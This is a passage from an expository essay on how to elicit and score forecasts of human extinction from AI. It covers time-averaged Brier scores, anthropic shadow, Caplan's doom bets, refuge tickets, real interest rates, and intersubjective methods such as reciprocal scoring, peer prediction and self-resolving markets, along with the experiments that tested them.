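Unequal scoring can also push forecasts upward. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, examined a rule that two forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and CSET-Foretell, used for questions that can resolve early. The sites averaged a forecaster's Brier score over the time the question was open. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question stays open for a year and resolves as "no". The forecast for those two weeks counts in full if the event happens, but makes up only 2/52 of the final score if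 it doesn't. Putting *e*₁ = 1 and *e*₀ = 2/52 into the formula gives a best report of 74% for a forecaster who believes the chance is 10%.

The distortion grows as the window shrinks. For a one-day window in a two-year question, a forecaster who believes 1% should report 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen print 99.86%, but their calculation uses 1 where their formula requires 0.01.) They also found a comment about a possible antitrust lawsuit from a forecaster in the top 1% on CSET-Foretell. The forecaster wrote that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" might take five years, and "I wouldn't care about my Foretell predictions then".

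A site can fix this fault by dividing every score by the planned length of the question, so that two weeks of forecasts count equally however the question ends. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of a question about nuclear war opened at the start of the Cuban missile crisis. The uncorrected rule would have encouraged forecasters to exaggerate the risk just when honest forecasts mattered most. Forecasters who didn't expect to survive a nuclear war would have had an incentive to understate the risk, and changing the divisor would not have removed it.

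### How little one century can tell

Even an incorruptible scorer would learn very little from the outcome. In the large extinction tournament of 2022, the median AI expert gave extinction by AI before 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Take someone who is sure that one of these two figures is right and splits their belief evenly between them. The chance of survival is 97% if the experts are right and 99.62% if the superforecasters are. If humanity is still here in 2100, this person's credence in the experts' figure becomes

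0.5 × 0.97 / (0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.9962) = 49.3%

Several decades of waiting would have moved them by less than one percentage point. Extinction by AI would be stronger evidence, since it is about 7.9 times as likely on the experts' figure. It would raise the credence in that figure to 89%, but no one would be alive to make the update.

Now imagine an observer outside the universe who can watch many independent copies of the century. The observer measures evidence by how many times more likely the results are on one figure than on the other. These ratios multiply from world to world, so their logarithms add up. Each world that ends in extinction adds ln(0.03 / 0.0038), or 2.066, in favor of 3%. Each world that survives subtracts ln(0.9962 / 0.97), or 0.0267. If 3% is the right figure, the average gain per world is

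0.03 × 2.066 − 0.97 × 0.0267 = 0.0361

Evidence of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20, or 2.996, and 2.996 / 0.0361 is about 83. So the observer would need about 83 worlds on average, of which two or three would typically end in extinction. But there is a 28% chance that at most one of the 83 would end that way, and then the evidence would favor the wrong figure. If 0.38% is right, reaching 20 to 1 in its favor takes about 160 worlds.

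Survival is a serious test only for very high forecasts of extinction. If someone thought a 95% chance of extinction by 2030 and a 1% chance were equally likely to be the right forecast, and humanity survived to 2030, their credence in the 95% forecast would fall from 50% to below 5%.

### Whether survivors can learn from having survived

All these updates assume that people may treat their own survival as evidence. But Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that risk estimates based on the historical record are systematically too low, because nobody can look back and find a catastrophe that wiped out all observers. For events certain to kill everyone, they wrote, we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

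Their main example concerns supervolcanoes. Suppose that each generation has a 50% chance of an eruption, and that life has a 10% chance of surviving each one. A generation then has a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives, and a 45% chance of an eruption that ends life. Among the generations that life survives, eruptions occur in 5 out of 55, or 1 in 11. Survivors who estimated the eruption rate from their geological record would, on average, underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

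The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts this arithmetic but thinks it leaves out half of the evidence. Life will probably not last long on a planet where half of all generations face such an eruption, so a long history is evidence that eruptions are rare. We can compare the two rates for a planet where life has lasted eleven generations and survived one eruption, in the fourth.

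| Evidence | Probability if eruptions are 1 in 2 | Probability if eruptions are 1 in 11 | Which rate it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived eleven generations | 0.14% | 39% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| The only eruption was in the fourth, given survival | 3.5% | 0.90% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.0049% | 0.35% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The shadow argument uses only the middle row. Survivors who use both pieces of evidence should believe roughly what their record shows, just as someone who flips a coin many times should estimate the chance of heads from how often it comes up.

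Part of the argument's appeal comes from an analogy with fishing. If a net has six-inch holes, catching only large fish is no evidence of how many small ones are in the pond. Thomas replies that this depends on why the net has those holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish, the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no small fish. In the same way, the fact that anybody is on Earth to look at the record is evidence about how dangerous Earth has been.

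Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who has watched Earth throughout and would have seen life there die out if it had. Jill can clearly learn from Earth's survival. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows everything that Jill knows about its history. He couldn't have observed the alternative, but that doesn't change what he did observe. They differ only in that he is Jack and she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should be evidence about volcanoes.

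This last step is open to dispute. Some philosophers start from a person who doesn't yet know who they are, and ask how likely that person was to turn out to be Jack. The answer can depend on how many people ever live, which depends on the eruptions. Thomas expects disagreement, but holds that we shouldn't need a theory of such strange situations before we can reason in the ordinary way about known chances.

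Thomas has the stronger argument. If survival never counted as evidence, someone who predicted every January that everyone would be dead by December could never lose credibility. But the dispute makes little difference when comparing the two tournament medians. Survivors in 2100 who had started with 50% credence in the higher median should lower it to 49.3% on Thomas's view, and keep it at 50% on the extreme version of the shadow argument.

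Observer selection matters more for the long natural record. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. According to Thomas, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated in 2019 that surviving this long is a million times more likely if the annual extinction risk is 1 in 100 million than if it is 7 in 100,000. They worried that observer selection might undermine this result, but Thomas argues that it doesn't. Even so, the record limits estimates only for risks that humans have faced throughout that time, which don't include advanced AI.

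### Bets that pay the pessimist first

A bet on extinction can work even though nobody would be left to settle it, if the optimist pays in advance. The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI will destroy humanity (Caplan 2017, *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*). Caplan paid $100 at the start of 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then.

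The odds look like even money, but the probability they imply depends on the value of having money early. Suppose that a bettor, if certain the world would survive, would need a real return of *r* per year to give up money now for money in 2030. Taking the $100 breaks even when it equals the expected repayment, discounted over 13 years:

100 = (1 − *p*) × 200 / (1 + *r*)¹³

The break-even probability of doom is therefore 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³ / 2. A pessimist gains from the bet if their credence is above this, and an optimist with the same *r* gains if theirs is below it.

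In 2026 Caplan made a second bet, with Greg Colbourn. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying $250 for a promise of $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to the same date. The money doubles in under four years, instead of thirteen as in the first bet, so interest accounts for much less of the gain.

| Real return *r* | Break-even probability over 13 years | Break-even probability over 4 years |
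|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |
| 10% | none needed | 27% |

At a real interest rate of 5.5%, the first bet is a fair loan between two people who both think doom is impossible. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real rates would stay below that level. Colbourn's terms are much harder to explain as a loan, because someone who saw no risk would accept them only if getting the money early was worth almost 19% a year to them.

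The bets are still poor measurements of belief. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at a real rate of 3% should do that before accepting Caplan's first offer, however likely they think doom is, because neither lender will collect if the world ends. Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, which is some evidence that people don't manage their money according to the probabilities they state. But spending money quickly may not be worth much to someone who expects to die, and a pessimist who sets the money aside to cover a possible repayment gets no benefit from being paid first. Yudkowsky also had another motive, which the terms required Caplan to announce. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky hoped to use that winning record to help the world survive.

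Ordinary prediction markets don't pay the pessimist up front, so someone who bets on extinction can profit only by selling the bet to somebody more worried. On Manifold, where people trade with play money, a list beside the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* showed a 7% chance that AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. A market on nearly the same event showed 12%, but it was due to cancel in 2027 and return everyone's stake. Someone who thought 12% was far too high would therefore earn nothing by betting against it and holding the bet until then. Holding the same bet in the 7% market would earn about 7.5% of the stake, paid in 2030. This difference in settlement rules could explain the five-point gap even if traders in both markets held the same beliefs.

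### Refuge tickets

The economist Robin Hanson wanted a tradable asset that would keep its value until very close to the end. In *Refuge Markets*, on Overcoming Bias, he proposed tickets that admit the holder to a refuge built to withstand disasters. Because the ticket's benefit is entry to the refuge, nobody has to collect a payment after the catastrophe. The price should rise if people become more afraid.

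A ticket's price also reflects how pleasant the refuge is and how many places it has. Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore suggested comparing it with the price of a place at a resort. If a week at a resort costs $1,000 and the same week at a similar refuge costs $1,500, the extra $500 is the price of protection. If a buyer would pay $1 million for a place once disaster was certain, that premium implies a 0.05% chance of disaster that week. Nobody knows what a buyer would really pay then, but a government comparing policies may not need to know. If the premium would be $500 under one policy and $250 under another, traders think the risk is half as large under the second.

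The refuge's managers might turn ticket holders away. Hanson answered that prices can be useful as long as there is a substantial chance that the managers will honor the tickets, and that comparisons between policies are distorted only if this chance depends on the policy. *Bets on an Extreme Future*, a post on the same idea, adds that refuge tickets are relevant only to disasters in which shelters help and people have time to reach them.

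Another post, *Futarchy xrisks and near misses*, points out that a rational bettor on such a risk makes money only if the disaster happens. Other markets become accurate partly because good traders win repeatedly and so have more to invest. Here, traders who underestimate the danger would profit in every year without a disaster, and might hold most of the money in the market by the time one happened.

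Refuge tickets fail to measure the risk of literal extinction for a simpler reason. Their price reflects the risk of disasters that some people can survive. If a refuge saves its occupants for good, humanity isn't extinct, and if it doesn't, the ticket was worth at most a few extra weeks of life.

### Reading the risk from interest rates

Government bonds are a much larger market, and people don't buy them to express a view about AI. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected AI either to transform the economy or to kill everyone. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer later or don't expect to live to spend the money, so borrowers have to pay more to attract lenders. Since 30- to 50-year real rates were low, they concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off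 or markets were badly wrong.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the paper that grew out of this post, starts from the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *g* / *σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people discount the future, *g* is consumption growth, and *σ* is how willing people are to shift consumption from one year to another. With *ρ* at 1%, *σ* at 1 and growth at 1%, the interest rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the interest rate would be 31%. Extinction risk raises *ρ*, so each percentage point of risk per year adds about one point to the interest rate.

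Extinction risk would therefore raise real interest rates much less than explosive growth would. Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade is about 1.05% a year, so if every investor shared it, ten-year real rates would be about one percentage point higher. In March 2026, on the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within historical norms. Halperin thinks this is evidence against 30% growth arriving soon, but that even 5% growth would be hard to detect. This rate is 0.75 points above the paper's 2% benchmark. If extinction risk explained the whole difference, the chance of extinction over 30 years would be 20%, but slightly faster growth or something unconnected with AI could explain it just as well.

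The latest version of the paper, from June 2026, is called *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. According to Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, it keeps the argument that growth and extinction risk both raise rates, but includes the possibility that AI could lower rates by making future incomes less certain, since people may then save more as a precaution. It also finds that real rates and growth tend to rise together across countries.

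Critics have mostly attacked the link with growth. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objected that "economic growth" isn't a single thing. Chow and colleagues themselves note that if growth brings a stream of new goods, people may want extra money in the future as much as they do now, and rates need not rise. Extinction risk would still raise rates in that case, but rates can also rise without any fear of extinction. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth before advanced AI arrives, and finds that this competition alone could raise rates well before any breakthrough.

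Bond market reactions to AI news are hard to interpret in any simple way. Andrews and Farboodi examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mainly around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner.

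In the simplest model, a bond that pays out after extinction is worth nothing, so a falling yield can mean that investors think extinction has become less likely. It can also mean that they expect slower growth or think unlimited plenty has become less likely. If the whole effect came from changes in the probabilities of extinction and unlimited plenty, the average release would have cut their combined annual probability by 0.098 percentage points, and all 30 releases together by 2.93 points. Unless the probability rose again between releases, investors must have started with a combined probability of at least 2.93% a year. Andrews and Farboodi find these magnitudes surprisingly large and consider other explanations. For example, AI may enrich people who save a lot, or improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

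In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) tested whether news explains the recent rise in the natural rate of interest, which is the real rate once temporary disturbances have passed. Estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020. They added up the changes in four such estimates during three-day windows around AI news and found falls of 0.23 to 0.35 points, so AI news doesn't explain the rise. News about monetary policy doesn't explain it either, while news about government budgets accounts for about a fifth of it.

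Movements of this size would hide the disagreement in the 2022 tournament. A 3% chance of extinction spread evenly over 75 years adds about 0.04 percentage points to the real interest rate, and a 0.38% chance adds about 0.005.

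## Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

An organizer who can't wait until 2100 can score each forecast against other people's forecasts, a method researchers call intersubjective scoring. The organizer can then pay the winners within days of everyone replying, so nobody has a reason to report zero merely because they couldn't collect a prize after extinction.

People scored against other people's forecasts may try to predict those forecasts instead of the event itself. Keynes described a similar game in 1936. A newspaper asks its readers to pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible contestant ignores their own taste and guesses what the others will choose, knowing that the others are doing the same. Designers of intersubjective scores have to find conditions under which a person's best guess about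 other people's forecasts is also their honest forecast of the event.

### From matching answers to proxy scoring

The simplest scheme rewards people when their answers match. In 2004 the computer scientists Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a game that showed two players the same picture and rewarded them if they typed the same label. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, illustrates the weakness of this scheme with a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognizes the species should still type "lynx" to get the reward, because the partner probably won't know which lynx it is. Rewarding matches can collect what everybody knows, but it gives people a reason to withhold anything else.

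Proxy scoring compares each forecaster with a group instead of a single partner. Each forecaster reports a probability *q*, the organizer calculates the average *m* of all the reports, and the forecaster's penalty is (*q* − *m*)². The average can be used in place of the missing outcome because it is usually more accurate than a typical individual forecast.

A forecaster minimizes this penalty by reporting the value they expect *m* to have. This value matches their own credence only if they think the crowd is as likely to err in one direction as the other. Someone who thinks the crowd underestimates the risk does better by reporting a lower probability than they believe. Witkowski and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2017, acknowledged that it does not guarantee honest reporting in theory.

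### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) suggests a more selective version. The organizer recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two separate teams, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The prize is larger when the squared distance between the prediction and that median is smaller.

The main difficulty is that forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing can settle on a careless answer. Suppose three forecasters are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling, and they win only if all three agree. Whichever answer they agree on, nobody gains by switching alone. The two less careful answers stop being stable if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always does the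 serious modeling, and expects such modeling to lead everybody to the same figure. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* described the most accurate answer as the Schelling point, meaning the one that people settle on when they can't consult each other.

It is reasonable to expect careful people to make similar forecasts of next month's oil price, but not of extinction by AI, because the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament ended with very different estimates of that risk. The tournament's organizers used reciprocal scoring.

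### A forecaster who believes 20%

Suppose Mara gives extinction by 2100 a 20% chance and expects the other team's median to be 3%. Her penalty for reporting *q* is (*q* − 0.03)², so it is 0.0289 if she reports 20% and zero if she reports 3%. If she isn't sure what the median will be, her best report is the average of the values it might take, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and the calculation doesn't include her own credence in extinction.

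Forecasters may also care about being right. Karger and colleagues represent this with a weight α on closeness to the truth and a weight π on closeness to other people's forecasts. Mara's best report is then

*q* = (α × 20% + π × 3%) / (α + π)

Mara reports 11.5% if the prize and the truth matter equally to her, and 4.7% if the prize matters nine times as much. In their model the two never conflict, because each forecaster expects the others, on average, to see what they themselves see. A larger prize therefore leads to more research without making reports less honest, whereas it moves Mara's report further from what she believes.

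Whether Mara can report 20% without hurting her expected score depends on why she disagrees. Suppose her reason is an article in a language that few forecasters read. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If anyone who finds it will persuade the whole team, the median will almost certainly be 20%, and Mara should report 19.9%. If the finders have only an even chance of persuading the team, she should report about 11.5%. If they keep the article to themselves, the median will reach 20% only if more than half the team find it separately. The chance of that is less than one in a billion, so she should report 3% and leave the article out.

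Mara may instead have read the same things as everyone else and found them more alarming, much as Coxon and Prassas drew different conclusions from the same two pieces of news. In that case, the other team has no missing evidence to find, so reciprocal scoring rewards her for saying 3%, and the organizer never learns that a careful forecaster believes 20%.

One way to keep that information is to ask for both numbers. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) proposed "shadowing", which pairs every question that will take years to resolve with a question about the other team's median. Mara could give 20% as her own forecast and 3% as the other team's median. Her 3% would be scored within days, and her 20% would at least be on record, though she would still have no financial reason to think hard about it. Karger and colleagues call such scores a silver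 standard, to use alongside the gold standard of comparison with real outcomes.

### Peer prediction and the Bayesian Truth Serum

In peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, the organizer works out what each person should expect others to say, instead of asking them to guess. Suppose everyone agrees at the outset that AI is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If AI is dangerous, 80% of experts who study the evidence will find it alarming, and if AI is safe, 30% will. An expert who is alarmed should think that another randomly chosen expert has a 66% chance of being alarmed too, while an expert who isn't alarmed should put that chance at 41%.

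Each expert says "alarmed" or "not alarmed". The organizer turns "alarmed" into a 66% forecast, and "not alarmed" into a 41% forecast, that a randomly chosen colleague will say "alarmed", then gives the forecast a Brier score. If the others are honest, an alarmed expert expects a penalty of 0.22 for telling the truth and 0.29 for lying. The scheme works because a person's own impression is evidence about other people's. Everyone must start from the same prior, and the organizer must know that prior and how people revise it.

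The experts could also exploit this scoring method. If they all say "alarmed" whatever they think, each forecast of 66% is scored against a colleague who is certain to say "alarmed", and the penalty falls to 0.11, from an average of 0.23 when everyone is honest.

The Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, removes the need for the organizer to know the prior. Respondents choose one of several answers and also predict what share of the others will choose each. Someone who picks answer *k* receives, this time as a reward,

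ln(*x*ₖ / *g*ₖ) + *w* × Σ *x*ⱼ ln(*y*ⱼ / *x*ⱼ)

Here *x*ₖ is the share who chose *k*, *g*ₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, *y*ⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer *j*, and *w* is a positive weight. The sum runs over all the answers and reaches its maximum of zero when the respondent's predictions are exactly right. The other term rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted.

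Suppose the question is whether the chance of extinction by 2100 is above 5%. If 30% of respondents say yes and the group had predicted 20%, a yes scores ln(0.30 / 0.20), or 0.41. If 70% say no and the group had predicted 78%, a no scores −0.11. Mara's minority view can therefore outscore the majority view. Honest answers have the highest expected score because people who hold a view should treat their own opinion as evidence that the view is fairly common, and so should expect others to underestimate how common it is. This reasoning again requires a shared prior, honest answers from the others and a large number of respondents. The method also accepts only multiple-choice answers, so it can't distinguish a credence of 20% from one of 6% unless the organizer offers separate options for them.

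When those conditions fail, the scores can become absurd. Lehmann describes a 2019 survey in which experts forecast energy prices. An expert who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11% to 25% would have earned a high score, and so would one who expected a rise of 51% or more, but a forecast between those ranges would have earned a negative score.

In choice-matching, a later variant by Cvitanić and colleagues, each person answers an unverifiable question and a verifiable one, and their pay depends partly on how well people who gave the same unverifiable answer did on the verifiable question. Someone who thinks extinction is likely would want to be grouped with others who think so if they trust that group's forecasts of next year's AI incidents. The method works only if opinions on the two questions are correlated. Researchers who tried it in Warsaw paired a question about paying for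 solar panels with one about donating to reforestation. Only 54% of the people they surveyed thought the two were positively related, and 25% thought they were negatively related.

### Markets that settle themselves

Mara's trouble under reciprocal scoring is that the people she has to predict never see her reasons or her forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market in which they do see the forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, look at every earlier forecast, and report their own. After each report there is a fixed chance that the market closes. The final forecast *r* then takes the place of the outcome, and someone who moved the forecast from *q*₀ to *q* receives

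*r* ln(*q* / *q*₀) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*) / (1 − *q*₀))

The last few forecasters get a flat fee, because they are too close to the end for the payment to keep them honest.

If Mara moves the market from 3% to 20% and it closes at 20%, she earns 0.23. If later forecasters push it back to 3%, she loses 0.13. She breaks even if it closes at about 9%. So if she expects later forecasters to learn from her forecast, she should report 20%.

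If a forecaster reports honestly, and a later forecaster believes her and starts from the same prior, she should expect that person's credence to equal her own on average. She might still gain by exaggerating, since her score is higher when the final forecast is both close to hers and near 0% or 100%. Srinivasan and colleagues proved that this incentive disappears once enough people with independent evidence forecast after her, because her influence on the final forecast shrinks as more of them do.

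They assume that everyone shares a prior, reasons perfectly and knows that the others do too. They also assume that each person's private evidence is independent of the others' given the true answer, and that nobody's evidence is negligible. AI researchers who attend the same conferences and read the same papers don't fit these assumptions well. If later forecasters attribute Mara's 20% to a gloomy temperament, they will move the market straight back to 3%.

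### Forecasting the forecasts of 2030

A related method asks what probability skilled forecasters will give extinction by 2100 when they answer in 2030, and pays when 2030 comes. Suppose Mara thinks there is a one-in-three chance that new evidence will have moved them to 50% by then, and that otherwise they will say 5%. Her expectation is

1/3 × 50% + 2/3 × 5% = 20%

This matches her credence today, as it must if she trusts them completely. Someone who expects a better-informed judge to give, on average, a higher probability of extinction than their own should raise their own probability now.

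The 2030 forecast can stand in for today's credence only if she expects the future forecasters to share her prior, know everything she knows now, update correctly and say what they think. Otherwise she is predicting their mistakes as well. Her best answer also depends on the scoring rule. It is 20%, the mean, if the penalty is the square of the distance between her answer and the 2030 forecast, but 5%, the median, if the penalty is the distance itself.

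The method also leaves out any extinction that happens before the forecasters answer. If 2 of Mara's 20 percentage points fall before 2030, the survivors whose forecasts she is predicting face a risk of 18/98, or 18.4%. The difference is small over four years, but if the organizer asked about forecasts made in 2090 instead, the answer could leave out most of the risk.

An organizer can chain questions to cover distant dates without making forecasters wait long for payment. Today's forecasters predict the forecasts of 2030, the forecasters of 2030 predict those of 2035, and so on, with a payment at each step. Each link adds another group whose honesty and competence the earlier groups have to trust.

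### What happened when researchers tried them

Karger and colleagues ran the largest test of reciprocal scoring in June 2021, using questions that would resolve within a month. They recruited 1,479 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and excluded those who failed attention checks, rushed or gave impossible answers. The remaining 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. For each quantity, they gave a median estimate and four other points to show their uncertainty.

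The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. In the control group, a lottery decided who received five $100 bonuses. In the Brier group, the bonuses went to the people whose forecasts were closest to the actual outcomes, and in the reciprocal group, they went to the people whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. Another 17 superforecasters also took the survey. The table gives each group's median error on a standardized scale, where zero is the control group's average and lower is better.

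| Group | People | Error of the median estimates | Error of all five points | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No accuracy incentive | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring (*p* = 0.40), and both beat the control group. On the measure that used all five points, reciprocal scoring was slightly worse (*p* = 0.03). That difference is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the squared distance of every point from the outcome, so people who understate their uncertainty score better. The similar results on the main measure also don't prove that the two methods are equally good. Brier scoring improved on the control group by 0.18 and reciprocal scoring by 0.12 when compared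 by means instead of medians, and the experiment was too small to distinguish between those two improvements.

Lehmann considers the design closer to proxy scoring than to reciprocal scoring. In true reciprocal scoring, two groups of similar skill predict each other. In this experiment, ordinary survey participants predicted the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they had reason to consider better judges, so trying to work out the truth was a sensible way to predict those forecasts. The experiment therefore shows that people will make an effort to match a panel they respect, but not what experts do when, like Mara, they think the other panel is wrong.

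The same paper includes a trial in which two real teams, each with a dozen accomplished forecasters, predicted how many Americans COVID-19 would kill under various policies. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but the trial couldn't measure accuracy because nobody can observe what would have happened under policies the government didn't adopt.

Peer prediction has done worse. In 2014 Gao and colleagues had workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, repeatedly play a simple peer prediction game. Each player received one of two signals and reported one of two answers, and the researchers showed players the payment for every combination of answers. Players soon began coordinating on false reports that earned more than honest ones. A comparison group that was paid a fixed amount told the truth more often. Lehmann notes that the game was unusually easy to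 manipulate. Honesty also took no effort, which favored the fixed payment. A fixed payment may not be enough for a forecaster who has to spend a week reading before forming an opinion.

Most supposed tests of the Bayesian Truth Serum have instead tested what Lehmann calls the intimidation method, in which researchers tell participants that honest answers will earn the most money but don't explain how. This method works quite well. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who really had to donate gave 44% of their earnings. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77%, but only 47% if they had been told that truthful answers paid best. However, the effect depends on participants believing the researchers, who can't honestly promise that truth will pay, since that depends on what everyone else does.

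Experiments with self-resolving markets have had mixed results. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) found that when people estimated the share of black balls in an urn, a market that paid out on its own closing price was as accurate as one that paid out on the truth. Many participants had failed a comprehension check, so they may not have noticed the difference. In a 2012 experiment with 78 people, three self-resolving designs did slightly worse than an ordinary market, and none beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

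The most relevant result for extinction comes from Atanasov and colleagues (2025), who studied forecasts of low-probability events. According to Lehmann, proxy scoring made forecasts significantly more accurate than simply asking forecasters, and did about as well as Brier scoring. In earlier work, Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock tested whether proxy scores can identify good forecasters before the questions resolve. The scores predicted final accuracy extremely well in one set of tournament data but barely predicted it in another.

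Lehmann reviewed more than 25 mechanisms and concludes that nobody should yet adopt them for science, policy or business. The evidence is sparse and weak, mostly because the mechanisms are so complicated that participants can't respond to the incentives. Many participants were also poor forecasters, sometimes hardly better than chance, which left little accuracy for any incentive to improve. Lehmann argues that, since scoring against the truth isn't possible, the mechanisms should be compared with simply asking people what they think, which does reasonably well.

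There is better evidence that rewards of this kind can motivate effort. In an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, participants guessed which of two boxes of marbles was the right one, and could first do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from the right box. People betting on the truth did the most extra work, people betting on one another's answers did less, and people on a fixed payment did the least. Those who worked more guessed more accurately. Such rewards could help with long-range questions, where forecasters otherwise get no reward for research.

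### How a share of experts became a probability

Intersubjective questions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and the public every month since June 2025. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress. The institute's report presented this predicted share of panelists as a probability, saying that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

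Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and another member, titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked through the consequences. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The share they should predict is

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

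An expert who had the same opinion of the panel and answered 23% would have a credence in rapid progress of only about 4%. Someone who expected the panel to split 23 to 77 whatever happened could answer 23% with any credence. Readers can't use the published figure to distinguish between these people.

Some respondents probably gave their own probability of rapid progress anyway. The question was three and a half pages long, including its descriptions of the scenarios, and David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted misreading it this way. A footnote in the report gave a third version, describing the answers as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario. The average therefore mixes answers to different questions in unknown proportions.

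The institute corrected the text, which now says that the average expert thinks "23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who had co-written the work on reciprocal scoring, defended asking about the panel. He argued that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been rapid, but the panel's votes can be counted, and that a panelist who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what everyone else will say. Karger added that the report's main findings also rested on other evidence, and titotal agreed that one flawed question out of 18 didn't undermine them. The remedy titotal proposed resembles shadowing. People would directly give their probability of rapid progress, then answer a separate question about the panel that can be scored.

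A later survey avoided the confusion between shares and probabilities. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as affordable AI that outperforms most skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The institute can check whether the panel agrees, but the event is still a vote. A panelist who thought that such an AI might kill everyone before the panel could meet should therefore have given a lower number.

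### When everyone is wrong together

Disagreement between two teams limits how accurate their forecasts can be. If one team's median is 1% and the other's is 9%, at least one of them is four percentage points or more from the right answer, whatever that is. If the teams agree, both could still be far from the right answer.

Suppose everyone relies on a mistaken assumption that makes their estimates of extinction ten times too high, and each person also makes an individual error that typically multiplies or divides their estimate by three. In two teams of 50, most of the individual errors cancel out, so the team medians will typically differ by only about a third, but both will be roughly ten times too high. Adding forecasters brings the medians closer together but does not correct the shared mistake. Reciprocal scoring would reward both teams well, and a member who spotted the mistake would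 lose money by correcting it alone.

In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues accept that intersubjective scores are imperfect proxies. They would trust the scores only where they demonstrably reduce noise or bias, or predict things that researchers can check. Even a team that predicts next year's events well could share an error that affects only its forecasts of extinction, such as a false belief about whether people could switch off a superintelligent AI.

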